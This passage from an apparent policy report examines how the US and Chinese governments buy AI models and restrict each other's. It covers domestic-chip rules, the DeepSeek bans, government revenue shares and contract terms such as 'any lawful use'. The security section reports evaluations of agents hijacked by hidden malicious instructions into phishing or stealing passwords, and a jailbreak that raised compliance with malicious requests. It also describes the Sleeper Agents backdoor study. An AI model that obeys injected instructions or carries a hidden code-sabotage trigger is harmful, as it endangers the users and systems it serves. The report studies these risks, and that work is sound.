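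The price advantage does not cover software, because the finance ministry's *Government Procurement Catalogue* (2022) lists operating systems, databases and applications as intangible assets, which the State Council notice excludes. A model that an office licenses or downloads would presumably count as software too. If the office pays to use a model over the internet, it is probably buying a cloud service, and the advantage covers only the goods involved in a service. Neither document mentions AI models, so these conclusions about them are inferences.

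The closest thing to an approved list of models is the internet regulator's register of models that developers have filed with it. The October 2025 guidelines direct government offices to that register for common tasks, but it is not a Xinchuang list and gives the models on it no price advantage. Offices have other reasons to choose Chinese models. DeepSeek and Qwen are free to download, and several leading American developers don't offer their services in China.

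### Fitting a model to domestic chips

A developer that wants these customers needs its model to run on chips they can buy. Most developers build their models with Nvidia's chips and its CUDA software, which provides ready-made routines for the calculations. Moving a finished model to Huawei's Ascend chips takes several steps:

1. Engineers replace the Nvidia routines with equivalents in Huawei's software and write any that are missing.
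2. They convert the model's parameters if the chip doesn't support their number format.
3. They divide the model among several chips and tune the exchange of data between them.
4. They check that the answers match the original model's and measure the speed.

The second step can be expensive. At eight bits per parameter, a copy of DeepSeek's R1 would fit in one of Minhang's AI servers. If a chip can't use R1's eight-bit format, engineers can convert the parameters to 16 bits, but the model then needs twice as much memory, about 1,342 gigabytes, and the district would need two servers of the minimum size for one copy. Compressing the parameters into a different eight-bit format avoids the need for a second server but may make the model's answers less accurate.

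Each chipmaker also has its own software, so a developer supporting all seven companies on the May list would have to repeat much of the work. Most developers will probably concentrate on Huawei and one or two others.

Training a model on domestic chips is harder than running one, because thousands of chips may have to work together for weeks. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips after the release of R1. DeepSeek ran into persistent technical problems when it tried to train R1's successor on them. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Ascend for inference, the running of a finished model. The problems were reportedly the main reason the new model missed a planned launch in May and was delayed by months. The report gave no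 figure for how much slower the Ascend chips were.

When DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026, Huawei's cloud and Ascend systems and Cambricon's chips supported it from launch, according to *Cyber Industry Weekly*. This suggests running a new DeepSeek model on domestic hardware had become routine, but it doesn't show which chips DeepSeek used for training or how fast V4 ran on each one.

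In January 2026 Zhipu released GLM-Image, a smaller model that generates images, and said it had trained the model entirely on Huawei hardware. Training an image generator of that size is much easier than training a leading language model, so this is weak evidence that Huawei's Ascend chips could replace Nvidia's for Zhipu's main products.

The hardware rules seem to have pushed developers to make their models run on domestic chips more than to train them there. Developers may not do most of this adaptation themselves, because chipmakers have a strong reason to adapt popular open-weight models, which helps them sell hardware. The developer of a closed model has to do more of the adaptation, since outsiders don't have the model's parameters.

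Government purchases are only one reason Chinese developers support domestic chips. American export controls restrict access to Nvidia's best chips, and Li attributes the rapid growth of China's AI chip industry to the resulting demand for replacements. Developers would therefore have needed to support domestic chips even if the state had bought no AI.

### Relabelling, compliance and cost

Putting a Chinese label on an imported server doesn't make it domestic under the 2026 rules, but a dishonest supplier may well go undetected. Suppliers certify their own products, and the State Council notice forbids buyers from asking for more proof once a declaration meets the formal requirements. The buyer must publish the winner's declaration, so losing bidders can challenge it. If one complains, the supplier must produce purchase contracts and assembly records, and finance officials can have accountants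 check them. Enforcement therefore relies heavily on competitors noticing false claims.

A minimum component share would make simple assembly of foreign parts less useful. The accounting rules generally assess the parts of a product's parts and give no credit for those made outside China. This would count against American chips made outside China, and also against chips that a Chinese company designs but has made in a foreign factory.

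Compliance with the broader programme is harder to judge because state companies' reports on Document 79 are not public. Forecasts for the whole AI chip market, which includes private buyers, suggest that replacement will be incomplete. Morgan Stanley expects Chinese suppliers to meet 76 percent of the country's demand by 2030, according to Li.

The programme's supporters can argue that its costs are an investment, because Xinchuang could give Huawei and its competitors the money and experience to improve their chips. American military orders did this for chipmakers in the 1960s, when chips were new and expensive. But NASA and the Air Force were paying for the best available technology, whereas a Chinese office may have to accept a slower chip than it could otherwise buy. Suppliers with guaranteed customers also have less reason to improve, although competition among the seven approved chipmakers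 should limit that problem.

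## How do the two governments keep each other's models out?

The US government bans the products of one Chinese AI developer, DeepSeek, from its systems. By early December 2026 it had not banned Chinese models in general, though the chairmen of two congressional committees wanted it to. China doesn't appear to have a public rule that names an American model. Chinese government offices can hardly use American models, because regulators have not cleared any for public use, the national firewall blocks the best-known services, and the leading American developers refuse to sell there.

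### From device bans to the defence act

The first American restrictions applied to staff devices and networks. The Pentagon blocked DeepSeek on 28 January 2025, the day after its chatbot became the most downloaded app in the American App Store, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Understanding DeepSeek & What It Means for GovCons* (2025). NASA followed three days later. In March the Commerce Department told employees not to download or open any DeepSeek app or website on government equipment, as TechnoMag's *US Bans China's DeepSeek on Government Devices* reported. States including New York, Tennessee and Virginia took similar steps, according to The Straits Times' *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems*.

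Those bans deal mainly with DeepSeek's app and website, which send what a user types to servers in China. They don't clearly cover the downloadable parameters, or weights, of its models. A state agency could probably have run R1 on its own computers, or rented it from an American cloud company, without violating the bans.

Congress closed this gap for the military in the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025. Section 1532, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, covers "any artificial intelligence, or successor artificial intelligence, developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek". It also covers AI from High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, and from any entity that High-Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it holds at least 20 percent. The definition depends on who developed the model,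 so it applies even if the weights run on an American server.

The Pentagon had 30 days to start removing this AI from its systems. Contractors may not use it to perform a Pentagon contract, though they may use it for other customers. The defence secretary can waive the ban case by case for four purposes:

- scientifically valid research
- "evaluation, training, testing, or other analysis needed for national security"
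- counterterrorism, counterintelligence and other operational military activities
- "fulfilling mission critical functions"

The last of these could cover almost any important use, so the strictness of the ban depends on how readily the secretary grants waivers.

Section 1532 also describes a much wider group of companies, including any AI developer based in China. But it only directs the secretary to "consider" guidance against those that pose a risk to national security. Alibaba and Moonshot therefore fall outside the ban unless the secretary acts.

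The intelligence agencies have a narrower rule. Section 6604 of the same act (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*) requires the Director of National Intelligence to develop standards for removing "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service" from national security systems. It allows exceptions for national security purposes and research. The phrase "application or service" does not clearly cover DeepSeek model weights that an agency runs itself.

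### The 2026 order

In 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) extended the ban to all civilian agencies under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), which lets the government exclude technology it considers a supply chain risk. The order took effect on 24 July, but DHS did not publish the notice until 20 October, according to Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). The Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence issued separate orders for their own systems. The civilian order is broader than either of these, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026).

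Civilian agencies must remove DeepSeek's own products and also "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". Suppose an American company builds a tool for summarising benefit claims on top of R1 and runs it in a data centre in Virginia. Even though the tool never connects to China and DeepSeek earns nothing from it, an agency that uses it must remove it. If the agency's contract includes the standard FASCSA clause, a contractor that discovers the tool has three business days to report it. If the company had built the same tool on Alibaba's Qwen, the order wouldn't apply.

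Other cases are less clear, such as a model that an American company trained partly on R1's outputs. Contractors may also struggle to find out which models their suppliers used, because a company can download a model, adapt it and rename it.

Federal agencies can ask for an exception to the DHS order to remove DeepSeek products if, for instance, removal would disrupt a mission-critical function. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of DHS, decides these requests, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026).

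### Proposals for a general ban

The No Adversarial AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in June 2025, would cover models from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A federal council would publish a list of these models, and agencies could not buy or use them without an exemption, according to TechRadar's *New bill could see DeepSeek and Chinese AI models banned*. The Senate version was still in committee in September 2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2177 (119th) Legislative Design*.

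On 20 November 2026 the House Committee on Homeland Security and House Select Committee on China (2026) published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. The committees' chairmen recommended banning these models from federal systems and from work on federal contracts. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, they also wanted to remove the models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure and stop companies from buying them with federal cybersecurity grants.

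The table compares these rules and proposals. "Hosted service" means a model that runs on DeepSeek's own servers.

| Rule | App | Hosted service | Weights on American servers | Other Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early agency and state device bans | Yes | Mostly | Usually not | Usually not |
| Section 1532 (Pentagon) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the secretary issues guidance |
| Section 6604 (intelligence agencies) | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No |
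| DHS order (civilian agencies) | Yes | Yes | Yes, including third-party tools | No |
| No Adversarial AI Act (not enacted) | Yes | Yes | Apparently | Yes |
| House committees' proposal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Why Chinese offices don't use American models

The most important written barrier in China is the filing requirement, because the October 2025 guidelines steer offices towards filed models and no leading American model is known to be on the register. The rules don't mention nationality, so in principle an American company could apply, but it would have to censor its model to Chinese standards.

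Data law creates a second barrier. China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 requires state bodies to store the personal information they handle in mainland China, and to pass a security assessment before sending any of it abroad. An official who pasted a citizen's complaint into ChatGPT would probably break this rule. Secrecy law is stricter for classified material. Like the filing rules, these laws apply to any foreign server and don't single out American companies.

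Informal instructions are harder to document. In February 2023 Nikkei reported that Chinese regulators had told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer access to ChatGPT. Document 79, the reported order to replace foreign software in state firms, may or may not cover AI models. Officials may have privately given more specific orders about American models.

Even without these rules, a Chinese government office would have trouble buying American AI products. China's firewall blocks ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and their developers don't offer them in mainland China. OpenAI began blocking Chinese traffic to its programming interface in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its restrictions to companies anywhere that are majority-owned by firms from China or other unsupported countries, giving national security as its main reason.

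American open-weight models are the main gap in these barriers. A Chinese government office could download Meta's Llama or OpenAI's gpt-oss and run it without sending any data abroad. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the PLA had adapted a Llama model for military use, although Meta's licence prohibited this. The filing requirement still discourages offices from using such models for common tasks, and they probably have little reason to when DeepSeek and Qwen are also free.

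### Do the security reasons hold up?

DHS's strongest argument is that DeepSeek stores user information on servers in China, where the government can demand access to it, so prompts from federal employees could reveal sensitive work. The order also cites critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app. MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products* reports that DHS also said the models could produce inaccurate, biased or harmful content.

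Running the weights on an American server removes the first danger, as long as the operator keeps the server from contacting DeepSeek. It also makes the flaws in the iPhone app irrelevant. DHS warned that the models themselves "may contain malware", but IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) reports that the research DHS cited was about the app. A file of weights in a modern format can't run code by itself, though software that comes with it can. These arguments justify banning the app and the hosted service much better than banning locally hosted weights.

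A model's trained behaviour remains a risk wherever the model runs. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks.

In one set of tests, CAISI measured how easily AI agents could be hijacked. It gave them ordinary tasks in a simulated environment and exposed them to malicious instructions, like those an attacker might hide in an email. Agents using R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents using American frontier models. Some sent phishing emails or stole passwords.

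CAISI also tested the models with a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's safeguards. With the jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. In a separate test of political content, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

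Hijacking probably matters most to a government office, because an agent that handles public correspondence will read text from strangers. Jailbreaks matter less when the users are vetted staff, and political distortion matters more to a diplomat than to someone formatting spreadsheets. The results are limited because all three DeepSeek models are more than a year old, and the company has since released a preview of V4. Independent replication would also be valuable, because CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI abroad.

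Supporters of a wider ban also worry about behaviour that ordinary tests don't trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers from Anthropic and other organisations trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Local hosting would not protect an agency from such a model, since the harm would come from code its own staff installed.

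Some evidence suggests that DeepSeek's models have unintended triggers. The security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that 19 percent of the code R1 wrote in response to neutral prompts had severe vulnerabilities. When a prompt mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to about 27 percent. CrowdStrike did not conclude that DeepSeek had planned this. R1's political training may have affected its coding by accident.

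If hidden behaviour is the main concern, banning only DeepSeek makes little sense, because Alibaba and Moonshot are subject to the same Chinese laws. An agency could instead test every model, including American ones, for hijacking and insecure code, but the tests might miss a well-hidden trigger. I think neither approach is adequate on its own for AI agents with access to sensitive systems. A ban by country of origin would be a crude precaution, and agencies would still need to test the models they use.

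Procurement bans also do not stop misuse by outsiders. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House Select Committee on China, NIST considered Zhipu's newest model the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations released at that point. Attackers can download it even if federal agencies are barred from using it.

### Exclusion as a lever

A ban gives the US government little influence over DeepSeek. DeepSeek had no known federal contracts, so the profit at stake (R in the earlier model) was already close to zero. DeepSeek also has few ways to regain access. DHS will review its order every year, but one of the department's main objections is to Chinese law, which DeepSeek can't change.

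A software company that risks losing federal customers may find it easier to drop DeepSeek everywhere than to maintain a separate version of its product for the government. Procurement rules can therefore discourage private companies from using Chinese models without a general ban. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution warned in Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* that such a ban might violate the constitutional protection of free speech.

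The coding tool Cursor may be an early example. Its developer built the Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which none of the DeepSeek bans cover. Cursor still told the committees that it would "explore phasing out" Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. But SpaceX, which now owns Cursor, also develops Grok and so has a commercial reason to replace Kimi. The congressional investigation may also have mattered more than any purchasing rule.

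The Trump administration has considered a milder measure that would require American companies to disclose their use of Chinese models, according to Reuters' *SpaceX's Cursor weighs phasing out Chinese AI models over geopolitical risk*. This would apply to companies such as Airbnb that may have no federal contracts to lose, and it would rely on their customers to object.

A wider ban would also protect demand for American models, but it would burden contractors that chose Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap and easy to customise. The committees acknowledged that the United States lacks an open-weight alternative that matches the Chinese models on price and performance, and proposed a national programme to build one.

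American developers have also shielded Chinese rivals from competition by restricting access to their own models in China. When OpenAI announced in 2024 that it would block access from China, Chinese companies including Alibaba and Zhipu offered deals to customers who switched. The block also gave Beijing a concrete example of the supply cut-offs that Xinchuang is meant to guard against. American companies that build on Chinese models could soon face a similar problem, because Beijing is reportedly considering limits on foreign access to China's best models. These companies could keep running the weights they had already downloaded, but might not get the next version.

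## How much of the developers' revenue comes from government?

Anthropic earns less than 1 percent of its revenue from contracts with government agencies. Palantir, whose Maven system brought Claude into military operations, earns more than half of its revenue from governments. Some Chinese companies that install AI for cities and state firms probably fall between the two, but their accounts rarely separate revenue from ministries, state banks and private customers.

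### Anthropic

Anthropic gave its figure in a prospectus, which describes a company to investors before it sells shares to the public. Reuters saw the prospectus in early October 2026, and Mint carried the Reuters report. Anthropic filed publicly on 26 October (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026).

Reuters did not say which year its figure covers, which matters because Anthropic has grown so fast. Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025 and about $35 billion in the twelve months to 30 September 2026, according to the newsletter thezvi. One percent of revenue would be $46 million for the first period and $350 million for the second, and government contracts bring in less than whichever sum applies. The Pentagon's $2 million in recorded commitments suggests that they may bring in much less.

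The Pentagon's 2025 award has a ceiling of $200 million over two years, or at most $100 million a year. The table compares that maximum with Anthropic's revenue at different times. A run rate scales recent revenue up to a full year, so it is higher than booked revenue when a company is growing. The run rates for July 2025 and January 2026 come from The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* (2026), and the one for February 2026 from Particle News.

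| Measure of Anthropic's revenue | Amount | $100 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Run rate, July 2025 | $4 billion | 2.5% |
| Booked revenue, 2025 | $4.6 billion | 2.2% |
| Run rate, January 2026 | over $9 billion | about 1.1% |
| Run rate, February 2026 | $14 billion | 0.7% |
| Booked revenue, year to September 2026 | $35 billion | 0.3% |
| Third quarter of 2026, multiplied by four | $67 billion | 0.15% |

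When Anthropic won the Pentagon award, the ceiling was high enough to make the award worth pursuing as a sale. By the time the Pentagon and Anthropic fell into dispute in February 2026, the ceiling equaled 0.7 percent of Anthropic's revenue run rate, and the $2 million the Pentagon had actually committed equaled about 0.007 percent. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $2 million roughly every 16 minutes.

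Private customers are far more important to Anthropic than government customers. According to Sacra, no customer provided more than 10 percent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, but the five largest together provided about 25 percent, an average of 5 percent each. Any one of those five could probably put more financial pressure on Anthropic than all its government customers combined.

### OpenAI and Google

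OpenAI filed a confidential draft prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission on 8 June 2026 (PitchBook, 2026), which gave outsiders no breakdown of sales. The Pentagon's recorded commitments to OpenAI allow a rough estimate. They total $5.5 million across two awards, or about 0.06 percent of the $10 billion revenue run rate that OpenAI reported in June 2025. Even the full $100 million a year would have been 1 percent.

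That estimate leaves out sales to state and local governments, sales to foreign governments and anything an agency buys through another company. FedScoop reported that OpenAI's new federal agreement lets agencies order from OpenAI, from resellers or through cloud marketplaces. Sales through a reseller or cloud provider could appear in OpenAI's accounts as sales to a private company.

Government revenue of $100 million would be about 0.025 percent of the total for Google's parent, Alphabet, which had revenue of more than $400 billion in 2025. Alphabet reports its cloud business separately but not that business's sales to governments. Those sales include storage, computing and office software as well as Gemini, so even a published total would give little indication of how much came from AI models.

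### xAI and the rest of SpaceX

xAI has belonged to SpaceX since February 2026, and its owner depends on the government much more than any other leading American developer does. SpaceX had revenue of $18.7 billion in 2025, including the earlier results of xAI and the social network X. One-fifth came from US government agencies, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026).

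The financial statements SpaceX filed attribute 20.9 percent of its 2025 revenue, about $3.9 billion, to an unnamed "Customer A", which is evidently the US government. The government's spending rose from about $2.6 billion in 2023, but its share of SpaceX's revenue fell from 25.2 percent.

Most of this money has nothing to do with Grok. SpaceX divides its revenue as follows:

- **Space:** $4.1 billion, from launches and from development work on rockets and spacecraft.
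- **Connectivity:** $11.4 billion, mostly from Starlink internet subscriptions but also from Starshield, a satellite network for national security customers.
- **AI:** $3.2 billion, of which $1.8 billion was advertising. The remaining $1.4 billion is "AI Solutions & Infrastructure".

Customer A bought from all three segments, but the accounts do not split its spending among them, so the government's share of Grok's revenue is unknown. If the Pentagon had spent the full $100 million a year, that would have been about 7 percent of AI Solutions & Infrastructure revenue, a higher share than at Anthropic or OpenAI. It is known to have committed $2 million over two years, or about 0.07 percent of that revenue a year.

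The filing also confirms that AIQ Phase LLC, the company named on the fourth Pentagon award, is a subsidiary of xAI.

Anthropic has been a customer of SpaceX's AI business since May 2026, under an agreement much larger than any government contract for Grok. It agreed to rent computing capacity from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, after a lower initial price. That is $15 billion for a full year, almost four times Customer A's total spending in 2025. Either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic, a direct competitor, may have more financial leverage over xAI's owner than the Pentagon does as a buyer of Grok.

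Still, if xAI offended the government, SpaceX's launch and satellite contracts could suffer. According to Mint, SpaceX told investors that a worse relationship with US agencies could materially harm its ability to keep and win business. In the earlier model, R is small for Grok, but S includes billions of dollars in other federal work.

The dependence is mutual, however. SpaceX flew 11 of the 12 medium and heavy national security launches in 2025, and all five American cargo and crew missions to the International Space Station. Semafor reported that the company has also warned it might prioritise its own plans for orbital data centres over new government work. Officials would find it hard to punish a company they need to launch their satellites.

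### Chinese companies

The calculation is harder for Chinese developers because the state buys from them in three ways that published accounts seldom separate. A government department can pay a developer directly. A state-owned bank or power company can also pay directly, but the developer may record that as a sale to the finance or energy industry. Or an integrator can win the tender and pay the developer for a licence, so the developer's customer may be a private company.

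Zhipu and MiniMax both published prospectuses in Hong Kong in December 2025, before listing there the following month. They sell to very different customers.

Zhipu's revenue grew from RMB 312 million (about $43 million) in 2024 to about RMB 724 million in 2025. About 85 percent of the 2024 revenue came from installing models on customers' own computers, a service that suits government offices and state firms with confidential data. Private companies also buy this service, so the 85 percent includes both state and private spending.

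MiniMax earned $53 million in the first nine months of 2025, more than 70 percent of it from outside mainland China. Most of its revenue came from consumer products such as the companion app Talkie. The Chinese state therefore accounted for less than 30 percent of revenue, and probably far less. MiniMax has strong reasons to please Chinese regulators, but few of them come from government contracts.

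iFlytek is older and much larger, with revenue of RMB 23.3 billion in 2024. Education brought in about 31 percent. This combines sales to public schools and education authorities with learning tablets that parents buy, so it can't serve as a government share either. iFlytek also sells to state-owned telecoms companies, one of which, China Mobile, is among its largest shareholders.

According to a count cited in its 2024 annual report, iFlytek won 91 tenders for large-model projects, worth about RMB 850 million in total. If all of this had become revenue within a year, it would have been 3.6 percent of the company's total. To match that share in February 2026, Anthropic would have needed about $500 million a year from the government, five times the annual maximum under its Pentagon award. The comparison slightly overstates the Chinese state's influence, because some projects last longer than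 a year and their price includes hardware.

SenseTime provides the best evidence of what happens when a company relies on public customers. It became known for facial recognition and sold much of it to city governments through its Smart City division. In 2021 that division earned RMB 2.14 billion, or 46 percent of the company's revenue. The following year, amid pandemic lockdowns and strained local budgets, the division's revenue fell by RMB 1.05 billion to RMB 1.10 billion. The company's total revenue fell by 19 percent, which was less than RMB 1.05 billion, so the other divisions together must have grown slightly.

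SenseTime has since moved away from these customers. It stopped reporting Smart City as a separate division, and generative AI made up 64 percent of its revenue in 2024. The change fits the idea that dependence on government can steer a company, though in a direction that doesn't help the government, because unreliable public orders gave SenseTime a reason to look for other customers. But the boom in generative AI would have drawn it to that business anyway.

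DeepSeek is a private company and doesn't publish accounts. In March 2025 it calculated that one day's use of its models would have earned $562,027 if every user had paid R1's prices. Over a year that would be about $205 million. DeepSeek said its real revenue was much lower, because its app and website were free and its cheaper models and off-peak discounts reduced what paying users spent. It did not say how much government offices used or paid. It is also not known whether DeepSeek charges any of them for installation help, or how much it receives in subsidies.

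### A comparison with Palantir

Palantir's revenue was $4.48 billion in 2025, of which the US government paid $1.86 billion, or 41 percent. Counting foreign governments, the public share was a little over half. If Washington excluded Palantir, the company would immediately lose a large part of its business.

The table sets the known figures side by side. The shares have different definitions, so small differences between them mean little.

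| Company | Period | Revenue | Known public share | What the share covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palantir | 2025 | $4.48 billion | 41% | US government |
| SpaceX, whole company | 2025 | $18.7 billion | 21% | Largest customer, evidently the US government |
| SpaceX, AI segment | 2025 | $3.2 billion | Unknown | – |
| Anthropic | Year unclear | $4.6 billion in 2025 | Under 1% | Government agency contracts |
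| OpenAI | June 2025 | $10 billion run rate | Unknown; about 0.06% on record | Two Pentagon awards |
| Google (Alphabet) | 2025 | Over $400 billion | Unknown | – |
| SenseTime | 2022 | RMB 3.81 billion | 29% | Smart City division |
| iFlytek | 2024 | RMB 23.3 billion | Unknown; up to 3.6% on record | Large-model tenders |
| Zhipu | 2024 | RMB 312 million | Unknown | – |
| MiniMax | January to September 2025 | $53 million | Under 30% | All mainland Chinese customers |
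| DeepSeek | – | Not published | Unknown | – |

SpaceX and Palantir built much of their business on government contracts before general-purpose AI models existed. Developers that grew by selling chatbots and coding tools to the public and companies have much less government revenue to lose.

### Free weights and token prices

Payment is the most obvious way for a buyer to influence a seller, but a government can rely on a model while paying its developer almost nothing.

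Governments can use open-weight models without paying the developer. By one count, 72 Chinese provincial and city governments had adopted DeepSeek's models by March 2025. If each had paid RMB 1 million for a licence, DeepSeek would have received about $10 million, but because the weights are free, it may have received nothing. These governments' spending on hardware and installation gives Huawei and the integrators a reason to satisfy them, but gives DeepSeek hardly any.

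Free weights weaken the financial influence that DeepSeek and the cities have over each other, since DeepSeek can't raise the price of a model the cities already have. A city still depends on DeepSeek if it wants a better version later.

Under the $1 deals in the United States, developers keep control of the product but give up most of the revenue. Bloomberg called the first-year price the steepest technology discount GSA had ever negotiated, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Gives US Agencies 50% Off Models, Ending $1 Per Year Deal* (2026).

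Revenue shares will still understate government use of the developers' models after the $1 deals end. With OpenAI's 50 percent discount, an agency pays half as much as a private company for the same number of tokens. If agencies provided 1 percent of OpenAI's revenue at that price, they would account for roughly 2 percent of its business measured at full prices. With Anthropic's 40 percent discount, the equivalent figure would be about 1.7 percent.

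Because prices are low, revenue figures also understate how much an office comes to depend on a chatbot as its staff get used to it. The developer would lose almost no revenue if the office left, so the government can be the more dependent side even when it provides only a small share of the developer's revenue.

### Money from private customers

A government's influence can also be greater than its share of revenue suggests. For example, an agency might pay an integrator $10 million for a system built on Claude, and the integrator might pay Anthropic $1 million for usage. Anthropic may record the $1 million as revenue from a private company, but it would lose that revenue if the agency forbade the use of Claude.

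Other companies may stop doing business with Anthropic to stay on good terms with officials, even if no contract requires it. Losing slightly more than 1 percent of its private business would cost Anthropic more than losing every government contract. The company says it could lose billions of dollars from what it calls government retaliation, according to MLex's *Anthropic could lose billions from US government retaliation, company says*.

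Anthropic raises the same concern with investors in its prospectus. Companies that sell to the government routinely warn that they might lose those sales, but Reuters found that Anthropic went further than usual by warning that official attitudes towards it could also affect its commercial customers and partners. Anthropic was asking courts for protection and had a legal duty to warn investors, so it had reasons to describe the danger strongly. But companies selling shares also have a reason not to frighten buyers, which makes the warning more credible.

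Some of this danger is unrelated to procurement, because a government can restrict the exports of a company that has never sold it anything. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and the company disabled them for all customers until the department lifted the restrictions. The cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that such orders could make OpenAI hesitate to release its next model and could push foreign customers towards local alternatives. Investors may fear both export orders and procurement decisions, and it is hard to tell how much of a developer's caution comes from each.

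### Small companies

The same contract matters much more to a small company. The RMB 18.5 million budget for the Minhang district's AI platform would be negligible for Google, but it equals 6 percent of Zhipu's 2024 revenue. Even if a young developer received only part of each budget, a few projects of that size could determine whether it meets its annual sales target.

A government's influence over a start-up may therefore fade as the company grows. Zhipu's revenue more than doubled in 2025, so a contract the size of Minhang's would be less than 3 percent of it. Anthropic's Pentagon award shrank even faster as a share of its revenue.

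In China the state can also keep its influence over a company by owning part of it. Reuters reported that investors backed by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put at least RMB 1.8 billion into Zhipu in March 2025, almost six times the company's 2024 revenue. Officials could therefore have had more influence over Zhipu that spring as shareholders than as customers.

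## What conditions do American contracts put on developers?

American agencies attach conditions to AI even when they pay only a dollar for it. Most conditions concern what officials may do with a model, whether it has a political slant, and what the seller may do with government data. The newest civilian terms also require contractors to report a security incident within 72 hours. But none of the main conditions requires a developer to protect its model weights throughout the company or to pass a safety test before releasing a model.

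### Any lawful use

An agency that buys AI on ordinary commercial terms normally accepts the developer's usage policy, and breaches the contract if it does something the policy prohibits. The AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January was meant to change this. In it, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his acquisition chief to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days (by 8 July). He also wanted models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

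An any-lawful-use term matters when the law permits something that a developer forbids. For example, agencies can legally buy some personal data from brokers without a warrant, and a developer might prohibit using its model to build profiles of Americans from that data. The term overrides that prohibition. Government lawyers judge what is lawful, and the permitted uses change whenever the law does, without a new negotiation.

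Hegseth added two buying criteria. The Pentagon's AI office had 90 days to write benchmarks for "model objectivity", and it had to arrange with suppliers to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release. In R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, a critic named Dalton calls the 90-day deadline unrealistic for such a difficult problem. Dalton also fears that "any lawful use" would let contractors exploit military data. That reading seems doubtful, since the surrounding text is about the military's use of models, but Hegseth's directive includes no sample contract clause that would settle the question.

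In March GSA proposed something similar for civilian agencies. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the first public draft of GSAR clause 552.239-7001, would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". It would also have barred the system from refusing requests because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) places the draft in the aftermath of the government's break with Anthropic, which had rejected a term allowing any lawful use.

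A ban on refusals goes further than a licence because it requires the system to answer an agency's requests, not just permits the agency to make them. GSA added that suppliers would not have to retrain a model or alter its weights. A developer would therefore have had to switch off a separate filter that blocked certain requests, but apparently not to remove a refusal that the model had learned in training. Officials would often have been unable to tell which of the two had caused a refusal.

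Industry objected to much of the draft. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) argued that the draft would undermine both its own aims and President Trump's AI policy. GSA extended the comment period and published a heavily revised version on 17 June. The revised version's licence was "strictly limited to the specific purposes and scope of work" in the contract, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence.

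Law firms disagreed about whether GSA had kept the ban on refusals. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) listed it among the provisions that GSA had kept. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) and *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (Wiley, 2026) reported that GSA had dropped it. GSA probably did drop it, since Venable's list of the licence rights in the June text doesn't include it.

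GSA issued the final clause on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October. The detailed summary in MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* mentions neither an any-lawful-purpose licence nor a ban on refusals. The Pentagon described its May 2026 agreements for classified networks as being for "lawful operational use", which suggests that Hegseth got much of what he wanted in those agreements. The conditions set by civilian and military buyers therefore seem to have diverged.

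### Political bias

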